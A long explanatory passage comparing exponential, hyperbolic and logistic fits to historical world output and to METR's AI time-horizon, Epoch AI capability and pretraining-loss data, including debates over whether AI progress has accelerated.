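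In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a rough test that uses only a few of the figures. Output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, and the world of 10,000 BCE would have had only about 15,000 people living at subsistence. The estimated population is 4 million, so growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it.

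However, this includes two centuries after 1500, when a one-off transition could already have begun. Christiano accepted that the result for earlier centuries depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If output that year was $137 billion rather than $78 billion, it only doubled by 1500, and extending that growth rate back gives about 3.4 million people in 10,000 BCE, close to the usual estimate. **An error of less than a factor of two in a single figure could therefore remove the evidence that growth sped up before 1500.** Garfinkel's own regression on population data up to 1700 was just as inconclusive. It put B between about -0.2 and 0.5, which allows both exponential and hyperbolic growth.

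Christiano still considers continuous acceleration more likely. He argues that without reliable ancient data, forecasters should prefer the simpler model, and that a hyperbola with random shocks needs fewer parameters than three separate exponentials. Garfinkel replied that the differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies count for at least as much as simplicity. As Karnofsky observes in *A note on historical economic growth*, nobody doubts that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution. The dispute is over whether that acceleration continued an older trend.

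Roodman also replied, in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output (B = 1), though any B above zero eventually produces a singularity. But Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He added that nobody has a simple equation that produces such episodes.

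Roodman pointed out that an endless series of Hanson's modes would also reach a singularity. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and each doubles more than a hundred times as fast as the last, the lengths of the modes add up to a finite time. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled 8.9 times under foraging before the doubling time halved 7.9 times, and then doubled 7.6 times under farming before the doubling time halved another 7.2 times. Over both transitions, the growth rate rose roughly as output to the power 0.9. A hyperbola with p = 1.9 would run through the middle of these steps, and with only two steps to compare, random shocks could easily account for the difference between them and the curve.

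If world output follows a hyperbola, its growth rate should already be rising, so several decades of steady growth count against that description. Under Hanson's modes, steady growth is normal until the next jump, and its length is little help in predicting when that jump will come.

### Steady growth since 1820

Other economists give most weight to the recent record of the richest countries. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by adopting existing technology, as Japan did, but they slow down as they catch up. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Together with slowing population growth, this suggests that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. GWP would then be about $115 trillion in 2037, compared with $500 trillion on the hyperbola Roodman drew through the historical data.

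The last two centuries contain more than six of the roughly fifteen doublings in the 12,000-year record. Output has doubled three times since 1960. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled over those three doublings, but it fell. This is stronger evidence about the near future than anything in the ancient figures.

Roodman replies that nobody has a simple theory of why growth per person has been so constant. Jones attributed it to population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth per person stayed much the same. A rising share of people working in research could have made up the difference, but that share cannot rise forever. Steady growth could therefore be temporary too, though a shortage of new researchers would slow growth rather than speed it up.

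Coefficient Giving also describes a more agnostic position, held by people who trust neither the models of long-run acceleration nor the explanations of steady growth since 1900. Growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons we don't fully understand, so they assign some probability to another acceleration.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) questions whether accelerating curves should be extended at all, though his concern is the intelligence of AI systems rather than GWP. Many quantities accelerate for a time, but an intelligence explosion requires acceleration to last while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude. In one hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months. Thorstad considers such growth so unlikely in advance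 that only very strong evidence could make it credible. A period of rapid growth is not enough evidence, as the history of world population shows.

Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and only an enormous increase in spending and staff kept Moore's law going.

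Falling productivity does not rule out a singularity, however, as long as the returns to research stay above 1. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold increase in research effort kept the growth rate constant over all those doublings, which implies returns to research of

λ/β = 21.5 × ln(2)/ln(18) ≈ 5

Thorstad's example would therefore easily qualify if chips could do all the research on better chips. In practice, that research would also need factories and equipment, and other fields may have much lower returns.

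Even if returns are high, we don't know how long acceleration would last, since Moore's law itself may be ending. GWP is a precedent for acceleration over several orders of magnitude. By Roodman's figures, output grew more than 5,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the 1960s, while its growth rate rose about a thousandfold. But that took twelve thousand years, and the acceleration stopped when growth reached about 5% a year.

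## Curves fitted to the length of tasks AI can complete

AI time horizons have doubled almost as many times in seven years as world output did in twelve thousand years. METR's record of these horizons is probably the best-known evidence on the shape of AI progress. Analysts have fitted exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves to largely the same measurements, and their forecasts for 2026 ranged from a plateau to an infinite time horizon.

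### METR's exponential trend

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, so its trend is exponential by construction. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days. The two estimates agree partly because both use the old suite's figures for the oldest models. Growth has been faster since about 2024, with a doubling time of around four months.

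METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

The newest horizon estimates are high but imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours, a little above what the long-run trend implied. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The point estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the gain over five hours could be anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

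In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the last point on the old chart. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, some of them far longer and some more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker where the work needs judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

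### A logistic curve with its inflection in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that the data support a plateau as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

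The comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this same error, measured in raw minutes, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. In raw minutes, errors on the old models barely affect the total. GPT-4, for example, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve that gave it ten seconds would be wrong by a factor of 24, but this error would make up less than 4% of the logistic curve's total squared error.

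Another of the paper's results shows how much the choice of target matters. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model that includes METR's as a special case. If fitted to the same target, it could not have done worse than METR's curve. They instead fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and its error in raw minutes was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

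The logistic curve does, however, imply that the horizon will level off below about five and a quarter hours. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which here falls in June 2025. With 15 models and a mean squared error of 27, the curve can't miss any model's horizon by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so the curve was at most 2 hours 37 minutes high then, and lower in June.

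Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to that limit. METR had added it to the chart in December 2025, but it is not among the paper's 15 models. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR published a central estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than twice the limit. Even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was slightly above the highest ceiling the logistic curve allows. The switch to a larger task suite makes the comparison inexact.

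### Two logistic curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which explains why progress could look exponential for years and then stop. It splits ability into two technologies: the base model, and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In the model, the horizon is

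h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

where b is the quality of base models, r is the quality of reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The two are multiplied because reasoning enhances whatever the base model can already do. As one technology levels off, the other can be in its steepest phase and keep the total rising.

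The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, improvement in base models was already slowing when reasoning arrived, and progress would plateau soon after mid-2026 unless developers made another breakthrough about as large as reasoning.

The paper also proves a general result about such products. Suppose k logistic curves have inflection points spaced α apart. Before the first inflection point, their product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single curve. Between the first and the last, it follows roughly

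f(x) ≈ exp(-(α/2)(k - x/α)^2)

where x is time. The growth rate of this expression is k - x/α, which falls steadily to zero. So a product of logistic curves bends downwards on a logarithmic chart, and cannot by itself produce a speed-up like the one since 2024. The fitted model can, thanks to the 1 in its brackets. While r is small, the reasoning term adds almost nothing, and the growth rate rises as it begins to dominate.

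The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when extending GPT-5's horizon with a doubling every 196 days gives roughly seven hours. By then both technologies in the model are past their inflection points, so each can at most double again, and the base component has much less growth than that left. Opus 4.6 passed seven hours in February, on METR's central estimate, so both forecasts were too low before they diverged.

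Nobody has a precise test of what happened after July, because the old task suite could no longer separate the best models. The November results count against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check. Progress could still consist of overlapping S-curves, since developers may have found a new technique in the meantime. But if another breakthrough can explain every predicted plateau that doesn't appear, the overlapping S-curve model predicts very little.

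### Singularity dates that have passed

A blog post had made the opposite claim in 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5. It fitted a hyperbola, C/(ts - t)^q, to METR's horizons. The idea came from physics, where some quantities become infinite at a phase transition, usually with a power q not far from 1. The post tried several values of q and got a different singularity date, ts, for each.

| q | Feedback exponent p | Singularity | Time from a one-month horizon to the singularity |
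| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

Each step in q delayed the predicted singularity by about half a year, and the fit kept improving until q reached 40. At that value p is 1.025 and growth is almost exponential, so the best fit had weak feedback and a distant date. The post nevertheless ruled out values of q above 3. It argued that an AI system able to do month-long tasks reliably could do any cognitive task, so the singularity had to follow within a few months. The range of dates from November 2025 to November 2026 therefore depended more on that assumption than on the data.

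The hyperbola's reported advantage over the exponential came from a fitting mistake. For q = 2, the post gave a total squared error of 0.209 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. A reader who checked the code found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors on the raw horizons. When both curves were fitted to the raw horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also did much worse than the exponential when both were fitted to the logarithms. The post's author accepted the correction.

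The same reader also tried a doubly exponential curve and a sigmoid. Both fit the points about as well as the exponential did, but the doubly exponential curve implies much faster future growth and the sigmoid implies much slower growth.

The dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have now passed, and no model has an infinite horizon. That rules out those three fits, but not hyperbolic growth with weaker feedback. A p of 1.2, derived earlier from plausible values for Jones's equation, gave a date of December 2027.

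### Four trends that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 blog post, avoids the problem of mismatched errors by fitting every trend in the same way, directly to the results on individual tasks. It uses item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Two further assumptions connect the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties to time horizons:

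- A task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need for it, plus a random amount, because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others.
- A model's ability depends on its release date through a trend, whose shape the analyst chooses.

METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a line to the horizons. The reanalysis estimates the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so if ability rises linearly over time, the horizon grows exponentially.

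| Trend in ability | Free parameters | Growth of the time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 2 | Exponential |
| Quadratic | 3 | Superexponential, no singularity |
| Power law | 3 | Faster or slower than exponential |
| Saturating | 4 | Levels off at a ceiling |

The author compared the versions by estimating how well each would predict a result left out of the fit. The scores, which are sums of log probabilities over the whole dataset, differed by at most about 6 points, which the author treats as a tie. Yet the expected date for a horizon of 125 years of human work ranges from late 2029 for the quadratic trend to mid-2032 for the linear one, and the saturating trend almost never reaches that horizon.

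A tie on this score is not surprising, because if a single result is missing, a model's results on the other tasks still reveal its ability, whatever the trend. The score is therefore a better test of whether the item response model describes the tasks well than of whether the trend will continue.

The power-law fit gives slight evidence of acceleration, since it allowed for growth slower or faster than exponential and the estimates were faster. With the linear trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

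The author also tried a trend with a finite-time singularity. The data hardly moved the probabilities for the singularity date from the prior, the ones the author had assumed beforehand. **The time-horizon data contained almost no information about when a singularity would come.**

A METR researcher pointed out in the comments that the main analysis left out the older models, and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. The author then refitted all four trends to the full record. The scores were even closer together, within about 3 points, although every smooth trend fit poorly around a visible kink where growth sped up.

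A longer exchange concerned the post's claim that METR overstated the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. METR's figure was 42 minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task chosen at random, because the hard tasks lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got roughly twice METR's figures. He guessed that the reanalysis treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

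The author admitted misdescribing METR's method, but the two sides did not agree on a number. The dispute affects the level of the curve more than its shape. The author calculates that switching between the definitions moves forecast dates by little more than a year, because it lowers all the horizons together.

### A ceiling on hours or on ability

Ge and colleagues put a ceiling on the horizon, whereas the saturating trend has one on ability, the logarithm of the horizon. The resulting plateaus are very different, even if the ceiling is the same.

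Suppose that horizons can never exceed 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work. A logistic curve in minutes has its inflection point at 5,000 minutes, when the horizon can only double once more. Suppose instead that the base-10 logarithm of the horizon follows a logistic curve, from 0 (one minute) to 4 (10,000 minutes). The inflection point is then at 2 (100 minutes), and the horizon can still grow a hundredfold. On this second curve, the gain in hours per year keeps rising until the horizon is about 68 hours.

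The two curves also differ before their inflection points. On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve in minutes bends downwards from the start, whereas a logistic curve in ability bends upwards until its inflection point, so the horizon grows superexponentially until then. A saturating trend in ability can therefore fit a record with some acceleration as well as a quadratic trend does. The speed-up since 2024 is evidence against a ceiling on task length close to today's horizons, but it is compatible with a ceiling on ability.

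Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the logarithm of human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

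METR's straight line smooths over the flat region, so its published figures mostly avoid the false acceleration that one might expect as models passed through the easy stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute its exponential trend.

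They do warn that the relationship could be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than the 30 hours that the old suite covered. If it is flat between 50 and 500 hours, for example, horizons will appear to rise sharply in that range with little change in ability. If it is steep, they will appear to stall. Neither pattern would be evidence of a singularity or a ceiling in AI ability.

### A horizon that becomes infinite

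METR uses a 50% threshold regardless of how often people succeed, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. An alternative horizon is the task length at which the AI model's success rate drops to that of human experts. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon of more than 800,000 years by this measure.

The enormous number comes from how two curves cross. Suppose an AI model has four times the human odds of success on one-minute tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies the human odds by 0.60 and the AI's by a smaller factor, so the AI's lead shrinks. The task length at which the curves cross depends on how close the two factors are.

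| AI's odds per doubling of length | Task length at which humans catch up |
| --- | --- |
| multiplied by 0.50 | 3 hours |
| multiplied by 0.55 | 43 days |
| multiplied by 0.58 | 4 million years |
| multiplied by 0.60 | never |

Once the AI's reliability declines no faster with task length than people's does, the curves never cross and the horizon is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity in a measured quantity, and according to the discussion of the post, the leading models had essentially reached it with Claude 4.5. However, both slopes are noisy, and the trend in the AI slope across companies became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added to the data.

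An infinite value here means that the fitted curves give AI at least the human success rate at every task length, though AI may still fail some tasks. This result relies on extending both curves far beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest available tasks. Like the singularity in Ord's example of a system that stops making mistakes, this one comes from the choice of measure. One participant in the discussion thought it better to extrapolate the overall horizon than the noisy slope alone.

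### Why the latest points decide so little

The curves differ most at the end of the record, where the measurements are worst. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, which take humans from one second to 30 hours. Only 31 take longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the human time for 26 of those because it had no usable measurement. A March 2026 note from METR tested how much reasonable changes in method would affect the horizon of Opus 4.6, then the highest on the chart.

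| Change in method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the third row, a model that did better on easy tasks would get a lower score because of the shape of METR's curve. The logistic curve METR uses for success allows almost no failures on very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks can lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

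The last row depends on a few tasks of one type, which account for most of a difference of nearly five hours. Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a set of five public machine-learning problems. On one of them, it succeeded on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans have large errors. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many that METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's best guess is a 30% correction, but it could not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

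One correction goes the other way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failures increases the estimated task lengths and raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

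The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. One bias that cannot be tested with the public data could still affect it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the listed times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks.

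Distinguishing an exponential from a hyperbola or a logistic curve depends on whether the latest points lie above or below the exponential trend line, so a good estimate of the average slope is not enough. Several of METR's corrections lower the newest horizons more than the older ones. A 30% reduction in the last few points would be much larger than the roughly 11% gap between an exponential and a hyperbola with p = 1.1 over five doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings, more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

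Running the models more times on the same tasks would add little information. METR usually gives each model several attempts at each task, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Better estimates require more long tasks with measured human times, and each of those takes an expert a day or more.

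### Horizons in ordinary work

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on research work inside the companies. An extrapolation based on Epoch Capabilities Index scores gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

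Part of this gap comes from comparing the best models anywhere with the models each company used. Comparing the same models reduces the gap to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even a modest share of such tasks would make an 80% success rate very hard to reach.

A constant gap would delay each milestone without changing the doubling time. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continued, the horizon for real research would follow a slower curve than METR's. But four months of data from one company are far too little to show the shape of that curve.

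## Tests on unseen data and breaks in the trend

Predicting held-out data is a stricter test of curves that fit METR's time horizons almost equally well. It can also help show whether AI progress has sped up continuously, as on a hyperbola, or at a break in the trend. On a hyperbola, the growth rate keeps rising, so if it has doubled once, it will double again in less time. At a break, the growth rate jumps to a new level and stays there, and we can't infer from one break whether or when another will follow.

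### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind. It examines four measures of ability. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two by applying a method like the ECI's to individual questions. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. All four scales are logarithmic, so a straight line means exponential growth in time horizon or in the odds of success.

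| Curve | Score at time t | What it means for the time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global linear | a + bt | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Exponential, with at most one new rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Slightly superexponential |
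| Quadratic | a + bt + ct^2 | Superexponential, no singularity |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, p above 1 | Superexponential, no singularity |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Doubly exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 - t) | Singularity at t0 |

Epoch AI's hyperbola describes the logarithm of the horizon, so the horizon grows as e^(b/(t0 - t)). Its growth rate quadruples whenever the time left halves, whereas on an ordinary hyperbola, C/(ts - t)^q, it only doubles. On a logarithmic scale, the ordinary hyperbola is a constant minus q · ln(ts - t). That curve is not among the eight curves, but the quadratic and the power law can approximate it for a few years.

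None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling. Epoch AI let the smooth curves bend upwards but not downwards, so only the two that allow a change of rate could have shown a slowdown. The study therefore tests how progress accelerated and gives no reason to prefer continued growth to a plateau.

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released before June 2024 and checked its predictions against later scores. It then added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again, and repeated this up to the latest release. The main measure was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period that Epoch AI chose in advance. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only models that set a new record and another that used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each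 time.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line predicted clearly worse, but several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

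Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real break in the trend could have gone unnoticed.

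The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The reasoning split's better result is also weaker evidence than it seems. The hidden data could not influence the fitted parameters, but Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, when it was well known that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have proposed the reasoning split, because OpenAI's o1-preview came out that September. The test period for the ECI was also only 22 months, which leaves room for just three separate six-month forecasts, all covering the same speed-up.

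### A switch or a steady acceleration

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The earlier ECI rate is much less certain than the later one. The confidence interval for the score of GPT-3.5, from 2022, runs from 104 to 122, and the one for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133.

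Even scores without measurement error could hardly show whether this change was sudden. If ability rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 a year for two more, the best-fitting quadratic, which accelerates smoothly throughout, is never more than 1.3 points from that path. Six months after the four years end, the two curves are still less than 3 points apart, which is within the uncertainty of most individual ECI scores. Two years after the end, they differ by almost 14 points. At 5 points per doubling, their time horizons then differ by a factor of more than six.

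A hyperbola with a feedback exponent p of 1.2 and a singularity in autumn 2027 can match the same averages, with the index gaining 8 points a year in the two years before April 2024 and 15 a year in the two years after. But its rate rises within each period. It climbs from about 10 points a year in April 2024 to 23 in April 2026, and would need to reach almost 40 by the end of November 2026.

Recent scores give a weak test of this. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, which is what a break in 2024 would predict. The hyperbola predicts 160.9, which is too high but still inside GPT-5.4 Pro's confidence interval.

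METR's task results are no more decisive. Korenblit, a data science student, extended the blog reanalysis that had compared four trends by adding a fifth with a break. The break came in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep as before. Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win", since weighting the trends by how well they predicted gave 64% to the one with the break and 36% to the straight line.

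### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

The sharpest break so far is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the figures Pachocki had released for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the models assigned the correct token about 2% more probability each year, and at the new rate about 17% more.

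This is surprising because each tenfold increase in training compute usually lowers loss by less than the one before. A faster fall could mean that OpenAI's training runs grew unusually quickly or that its methods improved. Raschka would like the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

The size of the break is uncertain. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The faster period covers only about nine months and a handful of models.

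The slow rate before the break also averages a period of faster progress with one of almost none. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of 0.08 within roughly a year. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, nearly three years newer than GPT-4, was little better on this measure. The exception in the second period was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 a year later.

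The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was simply catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power grew. A model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026, almost exactly at the break, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, enough time for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw does not claim to have proved this account, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

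The long-run average supports gw. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics in 2026. From GPT-4 to that model, loss fell by 0.15 in a little over three years, or 0.04 to 0.05 a year. This is slower than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as expected if progress in pretraining gets harder. The stall and later rapid fall could therefore average out to ordinary progress. A catch-up should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power, whereas feedback from AI research would keep the loss falling quickly.

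A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have distorted the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice as many possible tokens, so each token covers more text on average and is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were, which would exaggerate the flat stretch after GPT-4. This change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

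Toby Ord raised another possibility, that newer models do better on OpenAI's test because their training includes more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found little sign of this problem among models that anyone can download. Loss on code, web text and other material mostly moved together, and it made little difference which one Ivanov used. OpenAI's models may behave differently, and the company says its test set is small.

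### Anthropic's loss and the missing break in ability

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. On 4 December, Kaplan published the company's loss curve, and METR added a comparison to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two curves can be compared only by shape, because their levels are not comparable.

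This is roughly what gw's account predicts, because a company that had not stalled had less to catch up on, so its curve should bend less. But Anthropic's curve still seems to bend, and OpenAI's backlog cannot explain that. Both companies may have bought more computing power, found similar improvements or got more help from AI.

METR found no break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index to match the break in loss. If AI as a whole had begun to improve several times faster, capability scores should have started rising faster too. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, including those written while reasoning. A model that uses them better can score higher even if its pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they relied on each kind of improvement,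 and both indices let models write at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

Ivanov's results suggest how much reasoning models can improve without a lower base-model loss. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights to the loss of the base model and the release date. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved overall. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

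The 2024 and 2026 breaks are nearly opposites. Capability scores began rising faster in 2024 while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, but in 2026 its loss began to fall steeply while the ECI stayed on its existing trend. A general acceleration of AI research should show up in both capability scores and loss.

### One speed-up per company

Capability scores at one company, Anthropic, rose faster in 2026. From August to October, METR studied the company using staff interviews, internal data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

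The evidence for the doubling includes a graph of Anthropic's version of the ECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways to test how much the conclusion depended on the trend lines. The graph's recent trend is about 29 points a year. Mythos, a class of model larger than Anthropic's Opus models, began with Mythos Preview in 2026. If Mythos brought a one-off jump in scores, a trend line drawn through that jump will look too steep.

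METR and dprkay both reject the idea that a jump explains everything, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the graph quite well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the factor is 1.69. With Opus models alone, the recent slope is 34.8 points a year. That pace can't last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may have trained the newer Opus models on the output of Mythos, which would help them catch up for a while.

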